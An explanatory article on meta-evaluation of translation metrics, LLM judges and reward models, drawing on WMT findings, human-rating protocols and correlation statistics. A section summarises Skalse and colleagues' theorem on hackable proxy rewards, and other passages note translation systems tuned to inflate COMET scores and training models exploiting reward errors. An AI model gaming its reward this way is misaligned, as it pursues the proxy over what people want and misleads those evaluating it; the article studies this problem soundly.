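# How to validate LLM judges and reward models: meta-evaluation and the lessons of the WMT metrics task

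## What evaluators are and how the WMT shared task tests them

An evaluator is a program that takes the output of an AI system and returns a judgement of its quality, usually a number. Developers rely on evaluators because human judgement is slow and expensive. A translation company may have millions of sentences to check, and a chatbot in training can need a score for every answer it produces. But evaluators make mistakes, and a team that trusts a bad one may ship the worse of two products or train its model towards the wrong goal. Meta-evaluation measures how good an evaluator is, usually by comparing its scores with human ones. Machine translation has the longest continuous record of meta-evaluation. The Conference on Machine Translation, called WMT because it began as a workshop, has run a public contest for evaluators since 2008.

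### The kinds of evaluator

The oldest evaluators compare strings. BLEU, the best-known string metric, calculates what fraction of the translation's word sequences also occur in the reference, a trusted human translation. It does this separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the fractions and applies a penalty if the translation is too short. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the bad English translation "I don't speak Spanish!" Suppose the reference is "We don't speak Italian." The bad translation matches it on two of four words and one of three word pairs. "We do not speak Italian", a faultless translation, matches on three of five words but only one of four pairs. If BLEU counted only single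 words and pairs, the wrong translation would score 0.41 and the right one 0.39.

A related metric, chrF, counts sequences of characters instead of words. If a translation has "Italians" where the reference has "Italian", BLEU counts no match, while chrF matches six of the seven two-letter sequences in "Italians". This difference matters in languages whose words often change their endings.

Trained metrics replace the counting with a neural network fitted to human scores. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes one score from them. It might give 0.5 to the sentence about Spanish and 0.9 to the correct one (illustrative values). Its training data were largely human ratings from earlier WMT contests. CometKiwi works in much the same way but without the reference. Translation researchers call this "quality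 estimation", and it is the only option when nobody has translated the text before.

An LLM judge is a general large language model prompted to give a verdict. It might receive the Italian sentence, the translation and a request for a score from 0 to 100, and output the text "25". Other judges choose between two candidates without giving a score. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a prompt that presents two candidates as translation A and translation B and instructs the model to pick the more accurate one, regardless of its label.

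Reward models supply the training signal for another model. The input is a prompt and a response, say a request to explain why the sky is blue and one attempt at an answer, and the output is a single number. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses of which people preferred one, under the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A gets a reward of 1.3 and answer B gets 0.2, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 75 percent of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, warns that a reward's absolute value has no probabilistic meaning.

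A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 4 rolls and sells 5 rolls, and the problem asks how many rolls are left. Step 1 of a solution reads 12 × 4 = 48, step 2 reads 48 − 5 = 41, and step 3 gives the answer 41. A good PRM would score these steps something like 0.98, 0.04 and 0.03. A critic takes the same input and writes out what is wrong: "Step 2 is incorrect, because 48 − 5 is 43." These names describe how a model is used as much as how it is built, and one language model can serve as judge, critic or reward model, depending on the prompt and on how its output is used.

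### Comparing an evaluator with people

Suppose that a human rater and two evaluators have each scored the same five translations from 0 to 100.

| Translation | Human | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 99 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 85 | 52 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. X has the higher correlation, 0.84 against 0.63, even though it ranks the four decent translations in exactly the reverse order. Its correlation is high because of one very bad translation, to which it correctly gives a low score.

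Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of translation pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Y has all ten pairs right and gets 1, while X has four right and six wrong and gets −0.2. So the choice of meta-metric, the statistic used to summarize agreement, can by itself decide which evaluator looks better. Lavie and colleagues list sensitivity to outliers as one drawback of Pearson correlation, and WMT's main rankings now use measures based on order.

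For evaluators that return a yes or a no, the usual statistics are precision and recall. Suppose 20 of 100 translations contain an error, and an evaluator flags 25, of which 15 are faulty. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15 of 25 or 60 percent. Recall is the share of faulty translations that the evaluator caught, 15 of 20 or 75 percent. Accuracy would mislead here, since an evaluator that never flagged anything would be right 80 percent of the time. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is 0.67 here. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which WMT (2026) chose for its newest task, is Pearson correlation applied to yes-or-no labels, and is 0.58 here.

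### A WMT campaign from start to finish

WMT makes this comparison on a large scale every year. Callison-Burch and colleagues published *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* in 2007, and the metrics task has been part of WMT since 2008 (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*). Quality estimation long had its own contest, but in 2025 the organisers merged the two, so evaluators with and without references now compete in one task.

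A campaign begins with translations to evaluate. In 2025 these came from a sister contest that invited teams to build translation systems for any of 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The evaluator contest used 16 of those pairs, with the outputs of around 20 systems for each. To keep the test hard, the organisers chose source texts with a program that estimates difficulty from the source alone. Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs.

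Next the evaluators score the translations. Each team could enter one primary evaluator and up to two secondary ones. The organisers added baselines such as BLEU and COMET-22, and ran twelve language models as judges with the same prompt. In total there were 48 evaluators.

*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a 2026 entry, an LLM judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Its prompt asks for a score for each segment (the unit of text under judgement, in WMT a sentence or a longer passage), without a list of errors or a justification. Scoring the official test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. Garland and Berger tuned the prompt on human ratings from 2023 and 2025, but the 2026 ratings followed a new protocol, so they could not know what cut-off human raters would use to separate clean segments from faulty ones. They looked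 for a setup whose results changed little when the cut-off moved, and accepted a slightly lower best score on the old data. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they took 2,000 segments and damaged half of them at random. They concede that this is "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset".

People also rate the same translations. In 2025 they marked errors in every language pair, and in 14 of the 16 they also gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. Because their time is scarce, the organisers had them rate only the half of the inputs on which the translation systems differed most. The translation contest also circulates an early ranking based on existing metrics, which are cheaper than human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that this ranking may favour systems that use a metric to pick their final output,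 and that the human ranking will replace it.

Finally, the organisers compute agreement at two levels. At the system level, they check whether an evaluator ranks whole translation systems as people do, averaged over many outputs. At the segment level, they check whether it agrees with people on individual outputs. Small differences between evaluators may be luck, so the organisers test each pair by shuffling or resampling the data up to 1,000 times. They then work down the list from the top. Every evaluator gets rank 1 until one differs significantly from an evaluator above it. That one starts rank 2, and so on. GPT-4.1, at 0.849, and an entry built on OpenAI's o3, at 0.846, thus shared first place at the system level in 2025. The procedure is a little crude because, as Lavie and colleagues admit, two evaluators that don't differ significantly may still get different ranks. The organisers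 publish the data and code, so anyone can recompute the ranking with another statistic.

The 2026 edition covered 21 language pairs and added a commercially useful task, finding error-free segments that can be used without a human check. WMT released the test data on 23 July, closed submissions on 2 August and held the conference in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the findings paper, which is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

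### Two literatures for one job

Reward models developed largely outside this tradition. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that they do the same job as metrics, since both take generated text and return a score meant to match human preference. He also argues that the two research communities barely read each other's work. There was more contact earlier, when the metric BLEURT, released in 2020, was tested at WMT that year before becoming a reward model in 2021. By contrast, Gehrmann points out that the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, contains no evaluation of its reward model.

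To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025, with roughly 10,000 citations per field and year, and sorted the cited papers by keywords such as "metric" or "reward" in the title or abstract. Less than 10 percent of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models and reinforcement learning. Keyword matching is imprecise, and the paper advises caution with the exact figures. The 10 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often neighbouring fields normally cite each other. The venues are better evidence of the separation, because reward-model papers mostly cite work from machine-learning conferences and little from the language-processing conferences where work on metrics appears.

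Two small experiments test whether the separation does any harm. The first uses RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for reward models. In one part of it, the evaluator has to pick which of two translations people rated higher. The RewardBench-M paper reported that models struggled on the hard cases and called for "more sophisticated mechanisms", but it had not tested any translation metrics. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, with the two best models from the benchmark. The figures are percentages of correct choices, where guessing would give 50.

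| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

For translations out of English, the old metric CometKiwi beats GPT-4o in both directions and is the best of the three evaluators for Chinese. For translations into English, it trails GPT-4o by 12 points for German and 18 for Chinese. Over all four directions, GPT-4o averages 72 percent and CometKiwi 68. The table therefore doesn't show that metrics are better evaluators in general, and GPT-4o is by now an old model too. But a small metric that anyone could download already handled the hard English-to-Chinese cases better than the best models in the benchmark. The benchmark didn't include a baseline from machine translation evaluation, which would have shown this.

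In the second experiment, Gehrmann did the reverse and tested LLM judges on a task made for metrics. SEAHORSE is a collection of over 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. For 7,793 examples, the judges had to decide whether the source article supports the summary. Their correlation with the human verdicts was between 0.42 and 0.50, while a dedicated metric reached 0.59. Part of that lead comes from the metric's training on data from the same collection. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, more often than human raters did (73 percent), which suggests that the two models rely on similar features of the text. Other researchers have found LLM judges ahead in similar setups, and Gehrmann leaves open which approach is better. Where no training data exist for a dedicated metric, a prompted judge may still be the best choice.

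Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge, and acknowledges real differences between the two kinds of evaluator. A metric tends to measure one narrow quality under a definition that other organisations can share. A reward model has to score almost any task, and its criteria include when to refuse and what counts as offensive, which depend on the policies of the company that trains it. Two companies' reward models may disagree because their policies differ, and a public benchmark cannot settle which is right. Many reward models only compare two responses, whereas metrics usually give a graded score. A model in training also adapts to its reward, so it can learn to exploit errors that would be tolerable in a metric used only for reporting.

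## Why no single evaluator suits every purpose

Gehrmann's contrast between metrics and reward models is one case of a wider problem. An evaluator's accuracy depends on the decision it is used for, so a good result on one decision may tell us little about another. The first step in validation, before collecting any human ratings, is therefore to write down what the evaluator must decide. An evaluator can fail in a new job for four reasons: people may define quality differently, the evaluator may have less information, its scores may be used differently, and a model may learn to maximise them.

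### Four meanings of a good step

Mathematical reasoning illustrates the first difficulty, since one solution can be good in one respect and bad in another. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria used in the literature into four groups. The table applies them to the problem of the baker who makes 12 trays of 4 rolls, sells 5 and wants to know how many are left.

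| Criterion | A step meets it if | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | it is true to the question and to any documents that come with it | "The baker makes 12 trays of 6 rolls." |
| Validity | it contains no error of calculation or logic | "48 − 5 = 41" |
| Coherence | earlier steps supply what it relies on | "Subtract 5 from 48", when no step has produced the 48 |
| Utility | it helps to reach the correct final answer | "48 rolls are four dozen." |

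A step can fail several of these criteria at once, but it can also fail one and meet another. If we delete the multiplication from a correct solution, the subtraction becomes incoherent but stays valid, because 48 still follows from the question. Coherence is also the most subjective of the four. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the step "A part of something is present in that something", which counts as necessary in one dataset and unnecessary in another.

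Utility is the easiest to label because it requires no human annotators, only the correct final answer. Developers let a language model complete the solution several times from a given step and check how often it reaches the right answer. In Math-Shepherd, a training set of more than 400,000 solutions, a step counts as good if any of eight completions succeeds. But a model can recover from a mistake or guess the answer, so some wrong steps get a good label, and on hard problems correct answers often follow faulty steps. Lee and Hockenmaier also point out that when a model abandons an approach and starts again, the abandoned step will score badly on both validity and utility, even if the model corrects itself in the next line.

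An evaluator tuned for one criterion may not work well for another. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results and found that evaluators' scores for groundedness and validity were only weakly correlated on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. One evaluator, a cross-encoder (a network that reads two sentences together and predicts whether one follows from the other), did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below prompted language models on validity.

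PRMBench, a test of process reward models with nine classes of error, gave the opposite result. Evaluators good at spotting contradictions between steps, a validity error, were also good at spotting missing premises, a coherence error. This may be weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model produced PRMBench's errors by altering solutions, and people then verified them. Evaluators might partly be detecting the alterations. Strong models also tend to be better than weak ones at most things, so a correlation across models of different strength doesn't prove that tuning for one criterion improves the other.

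For process reward models, the important comparison is between validity and utility. ProcessBench tests validity by having the evaluator find the first wrong step in a solution, which human annotators have already marked. Best-of-N selection tests utility. A model writes N solutions, the evaluator picks one, and the result is the share of picks with the right final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report an R² of 0.69 between the two results, so a straight-line fit on one accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the other.

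A more direct test shows how much the remainder can matter. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on step labels from three sources: the completions described above, an LLM judge, and human annotators. When the models had to pick one solution out of eight, the one trained on completions did best on average and the one trained on human labels did worst. On ProcessBench the order was reversed, even though the human-labelled dataset was the smallest, at 264,000 examples, and the completion dataset was the largest. A developer who relied on either test alone would have chosen the worst of the three models for the other task. The conflict isn't inevitable, though, as the same team also got a strong model by keeping only training examples that did well on both criteria.

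### What the evaluator can consult

Even with the criterion settled, an evaluator's accuracy depends on the information it has. In machine translation, the main additional information is a reference translation, and a poor reference can make evaluation less accurate. Reference quality varied by language pair in the 2025 WMT data. Human raters scored the references alongside the machine translations, so Lavie and colleagues could compare the professional translators' work with the machine output. In five language pairs, including English to Icelandic and English to Estonian, the reference ranked alone at the top. In three others it ranked in the middle, for example between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian.

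For each of the two groups, Lavie and colleagues then averaged each evaluator's system-level agreement with people. Where the references were poor, agreement was 0.163 lower for YiSi-1, which matches words in the translation and reference by meaning. It was about 0.15 lower for BLEU and chrF, and 0.043 lower for COMET-22, which also uses the source text. For ten evaluators that work without references, it was 0.11 to 0.20 higher.

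An evaluator that doesn't use the reference can't benefit from a bad one, so something else about the language pairs must explain those gains. The poor references were for Russian, Chinese and German. Language models have far more training text in these languages than in Icelandic or Estonian, so they probably judge them better. This means YiSi-1's loss isn't a pure measure of reference quality either. "Poor" here means poor compared with the machine translations, so a reference that was good enough for the systems of 2015 can mislead an evaluator today.

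Comparing the same evaluator with and without references is cleaner. At the system level, TASER, the entry built on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.846 with references and 0.833 without them. On individual segments, it scored 0.549 with references and 0.499 without. References still helped on average, and they helped more on individual segments than at the system level.

A judge without a reference answer can be nearly useless on questions that have a right answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, which took about an hour per question, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. Each judge's own marked answers showed which questions it could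 answer.

The table gives results for GPT-4o, which had to pick the correct answer from two. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the judge and the experts always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

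The questions in the lower row are presumably harder, but that can't be the main reason agreement drops so sharply, since a human reference brings it back to 0.83. The judge lacked the correct answers. Letting it write its own reference lowered agreement further, as one would expect, because a response with the same mistake then matches the reference. Phi 4, a smaller model, had an agreement of −0.08 on the questions it had got wrong, which is no better than chance, and 0.75 with a human reference.

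The reference has to be correct, however. Krumdick and colleagues planted errors in some references and tested all five judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.69 when the judges were given the human reference, 0.46 when they had none and 0.21 when they had the corrupted one. A reference from an unrelated question did no harm (0.50). Agreement was 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that a person had checked, so who writes the reference seems to matter less than whether someone verifies it. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's own references, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

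These judges are models from 2024, and current ones could answer many more of the questions. But developers tend to evaluate new models on questions near the limit of what any model can do, where the judge may be no better than the model it is grading.

### Ranking, filtering and training

Someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better can tolerate a lot of error in an evaluator. If it scores every translation 10 points too high, the ranking stays the same, and random errors on single outputs shrink when the scores are averaged. These errors matter more to a company that holds back translations scoring below a cut-off, because either kind can let a bad translation reach a customer.

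Lavie and colleagues tested this second use on catastrophic translations, those with a human score below 10 out of 100. Many came from systems that used the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Latin letters for Serbian where the task required Cyrillic. For each evaluator, they chose the cut-off with the highest F1 score. This makes the evaluators look better than they would in practice, because a user couldn't pick the best cut-off without human ratings. The table shows some of the results beside the same evaluators' system-level agreement, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. GEMBA-v2 is an LLM judge built on GPT-4.1 mini.

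| Evaluator | Agreement on ranking systems | F1, English to Serbian | F1, English to Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| TASER without references | 0.833 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Second human rater | – | 0.86 | 0.78 |

CometKiwi was among the weakest evaluators at ranking systems, yet it caught disasters in these two languages much better than TASER or GEMBA-v2. Claude 4 was good at both, so the uses don't always conflict. But nobody could have predicted the failures of TASER and GEMBA-v2 from their ranking results. (For the Serbian problem, a few lines of code that check for Cyrillic letters would probably beat all of them.)

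Training systems on an evaluator's scores can also make it less reliable for ranking them. Some teams in the 2025 translation contest had tuned their systems on automatic metrics. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while agreement for BLEU and GPT-4.1 barely changed. The tuned systems had probably learned to get higher COMET scores than their translations deserved.

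The comparison is imperfect because leaving out systems also changes the test in other ways. Developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems to a control evaluator that sees only the translation, yet it gained 0.112, more than COMET-22 did. Its base network and training data are similar to COMET-22's, so it may have scored the same outputs wrongly. Either way, Lavie and colleagues warn developers against judging a system by a metric that played any role in its training.

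### A theorem about proxy rewards

How good would a reward have to be before one could train on it without any risk of this kind? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer a strict version of the question. They compare a true reward, which expresses what people want, with a proxy, which the training uses. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

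J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

In that case, switching from π′ to π increases the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when their true rewards differ.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the two clean rooms, 2 to 1. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

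The safe proxy for attic and bedroom becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else, and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0, while the owner scores the second higher, 1 to 0.5.

The main theorem says that this happens in general. Suppose the available policies contain an open set, roughly a region in which every action probability can move a little in any direction. Then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum:

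J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F_π(s, a) measures how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits usually counting for less. We can picture each reward as an arrow in the space of these visit counts, so that moving along the arrow increases that reward. Any open set of visit counts has room to move in a direction that increases one reward and decreases the other, unless the two arrows point in the same direction or one has length zero.

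The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because these sets also contain open sets. But for a finite set of policies, at least two of which differ in their visit counts, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the paper for the Alignment Forum, Skalse doubts that this is of much practical use, since such a proxy can be a tiny variation on the true reward.

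One bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training never comes near it or the loss is trivial. The theorem therefore does not prove that training on an imperfect reward will go wrong. In the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless cases. A robot that learns to wash dishes might in principle have solved climate change instead, with a low proxy reward and a very high true one, but nobody would consider the dishwashing reward faulty for that reason.

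The theorem also doesn't rule out using evaluators only for ranking, because twenty finished translation systems are a finite list, whereas training searches a continuous space. Even for training, the theorem applies only loosely to language models. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it can't adjust every probability independently, and the policies it can reach need not contain the open set that the theorem assumes. Skalse and colleagues don't fully resolve such cases. Under their assumptions, they rule out a general guarantee of safety for any reward that simplifies what people want. How much training a particular reward can safely support remains an empirical question. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

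### Stronger judges and panels of judges

It may well be enough to buy access to one strong general language model, but each combination of model, prompt and input is a separate evaluator and needs its own test. A general model can judge all four reasoning criteria if the prompt changes, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were among the best both at ranking systems and at catching severe failures in Serbian. But GPT-4.1, joint first at ranking systems, came far down the list on single segments. Stronger judges also still benefit from extra information. A human reference helped GPT-4o even on the questions it could answer. Even a strong judge has to be told whether its user cares about a valid derivation or only about the final answer.

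Combining several judges can help when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all err on the same items, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, cites a result on exam scripts in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger differences in marks more heavily. The prompts already included the full grading context, so the panel supplemented that information rather than replacing it.

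Other evidence is less favourable to pooling evaluators. The high agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gehrmann's test of summaries suggests that their mistakes overlap. At WMT in 2025, two entries that combined several models scored only 0.600 and 0.612 at the system level, far below GPT-4.1 alone. Pooling doesn't get around the theorem either, because the average of several rewards, or the lowest of them at each step, is still a single reward and subject to the same conditions.

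### Writing down the use

A specification of use can fit on half a page. The table has two invented examples, one for a translation company that wants to publish some segments unchecked and one for a laboratory that wants to train a model on mathematics.

| Item | Release filter | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Publish the segment or send it to an editor | Which solution steps to reinforce |
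| Unit | One segment | One step |
| Criterion | Same meaning, right language and script; style doesn't count | Validity; a correct answer doesn't excuse a wrong step |
| Information | Source text, no reference | Problem and verified final answer, no worked solution |
| Outputs covered | Product descriptions, English to Serbian, two named systems | Competition problems, solved by a model that changes during training |
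| Costlier mistake | Publishing a bad translation | Rewarding a wrong step |
| Pressure on the score | None: no system trains on it or selects outputs by it | Heavy: a different evaluator reports progress |
| Test to pass | At most 1 serious error in 200 published segments, in a new sample rated by people | Finds wrong steps that people have marked, and the trained model's solutions hold up when people check them |

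If the translation company later wants to use its filter to choose between suppliers, it should add another column and run another test.

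## Collecting the human judgements

Once the evaluator's intended use is written down, people have to make the same decision that the evaluator will make, on the same kind of output. Their ratings then serve as the standard for every evaluator, so an evaluator that repeats the raters' mistakes looks better than one that avoids them. Collecting the ratings involves choosing the raters, the question they answer and the outputs they see, then checking whether they did the work properly. WMT has changed its approach to each of these, largely because translation systems improved, and quick ratings that can distinguish a good system from a bad one may not distinguish two good ones.

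### Who rates

From 2017, WMT's official method was Direct Assessment. Raters saw one translation at a time, next to the source or a reference, and scored it from 0 to 100, mainly for how well it preserved the meaning. Because some raters are stricter than others, WMT standardised the scores by subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. An 85 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 1.5. Raters had previously ranked several outputs against each other, but WMT switched after a study found that raters were more consistent on a continuous scale than on a five-point one.

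Direct Assessment is cheap, and raters need little training. In 2020, crowd workers rated translations into English by comparing them with a reference, so they didn't have to know the source language. A mix of researchers and translators rated translations out of English against the source.

For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate many of these outputs again. The study covered 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments, with ten translations of each, two or three of them by humans. Six professionals per language pair used MQM, in which the rater marks every error and a formula turns the errors into a score. To separate the effect of who the raters were from the effect of what they were asked, the researchers also had other professionals and a crowd rate the same translations on a plain scale from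 0 to 6. The table shows where some of the Chinese-to-English translations ranked. WMT's column has nine places and the others have ten.

| Translation | WMT crowd, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last, below every machine translation. The two groups of professionals used different methods but ranked all ten translations in the same order, except that two systems tied on the simple scale. So the choice of rater seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison is imperfect because the crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three. The crowd's average scores also all fell between 4.83 and 5.11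 on the 0–6 scale, so part of their ranking was probably due to chance.

For English to German, WMT's raters ranked one human translation last of ten. Linguists had made it by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, behind the two other human translations. Freitag and colleagues attribute the low ranking to crowd workers' preference for literal translations, which are easier to check, but WMT's German raters were researchers and translators.

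With the new ratings, the average system-level Pearson correlation between the metrics in that year's contest and human judgements also rose, from 0.54 to 0.88 for German and from 0.32 to 0.55 for Chinese. Most metrics agreed better with the MQM ranking than WMT's own human scores did. This comparison assumes that MQM is correct, and the second group of professionals' ratings support that assumption. WMT's metrics task moved to MQM in the same year.

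For many languages, though, trained professionals are hard to find. Kocmi and colleagues report that in the 2025 contest, professional translators rated Estonian, linguists and students at Charles University rated Czech, and a paid crowd of bilingual speakers rated six languages, including Serbian, Maasai and Bhojpuri. The average time per segment ranged from 23 seconds for Ukrainian to 101 seconds for Italian. If an evaluator agrees with people less in one language than in another, differences between the raters may be the reason.

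### Two consistent panels that disagree

Trusting a group of raters because its members agree with each other is risky, as Narayanan (2026) shows in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. The study uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan then had an open language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judge the same summaries. The judge's score was the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The ranges in the table cover the four criteria.

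| Scores compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and expert average | 0.43–0.61 |
| Judge and crowd average | 0.03–0.07 |
| Expert average and crowd average | 0.01–0.07 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.60–0.93 |
| One crowd worker and the other crowd workers | 0.61–0.63 |

The same judge can appear fairly good or useless, depending on whose ratings it is compared with. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times its size, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. The experts predict the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does, so a weak judge can't be the explanation. Each crowd worker's scores do predict those of the other four, so the crowd's ratings aren't random noise.

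To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan calculated how much of the variance in its ratings depends on which system wrote the summary:

η² = Σ (mean rating of the summary's system − overall mean)² / Σ (summary's rating − overall mean)²

Both sums run over all summaries. Suppose system A's four summaries get 4, 4, 5 and 5, and system B's get 2, 2, 3 and 3. The overall mean is 3.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 10. If we replace every rating with its system's mean, 4.5 or 2.5, the squared deviations add up to 8. So η² is 0.8, which means that the difference between the systems accounts for 80% of the variation in the ratings. If both systems had the same mean, η² would be 0, and we couldn't use the ratings to rank them.

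The share of variance in the ratings explained by which system wrote the summary (η²) was between 0.18 and 0.34 for the experts. For the crowd it was between 0.006 and 0.012, close to the 0.009 expected by chance with 16 systems. Grouping the crowd's ratings by news article instead gave 0.11 to 0.16, compared with 0.06 expected by chance. The crowd therefore responded partly to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, but apparently not to the differences between systems. A developer can run this check on any dataset that records which system wrote each text. A value near zero is a warning if the aim is to rank systems, but a high value doesn't prove that the raters measured the right thing.

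Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowd rated once and alone. In the first round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowd did, so the result doesn't show that crowd workers are bad raters. It also comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt per criterion.

Another possible explanation is that the crowd's ratings were at some point attached to the wrong summaries of the same article. This would produce much the same data, in which workers agree with each other but their ratings show some effect of the article, none of the system and hardly any correlation with the experts' ratings. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published agreement figures within each panel, but such a mix-up would leave those figures unchanged. Having new raters score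 a few dozen of the summaries would probably show whether this happened.

Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed this comparison on single items. The others lacked a second panel, merged the ratings or failed some other requirement. Anyone who collects ratings can avoid part of this problem by publishing each rater's scores separately, labelled with the rater's group. Anyone who claims that a judge "agrees with humans" should specify which raters they mean.

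### What raters are asked

Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a rater reads each segment within its document and highlights every error, up to five. For each error, the rater picks a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless. In the version by Freitag and colleagues, the penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled for raters to pick out individual errors. To set these weights, they varied the penalty for a major error from 1 to 10 and found that 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

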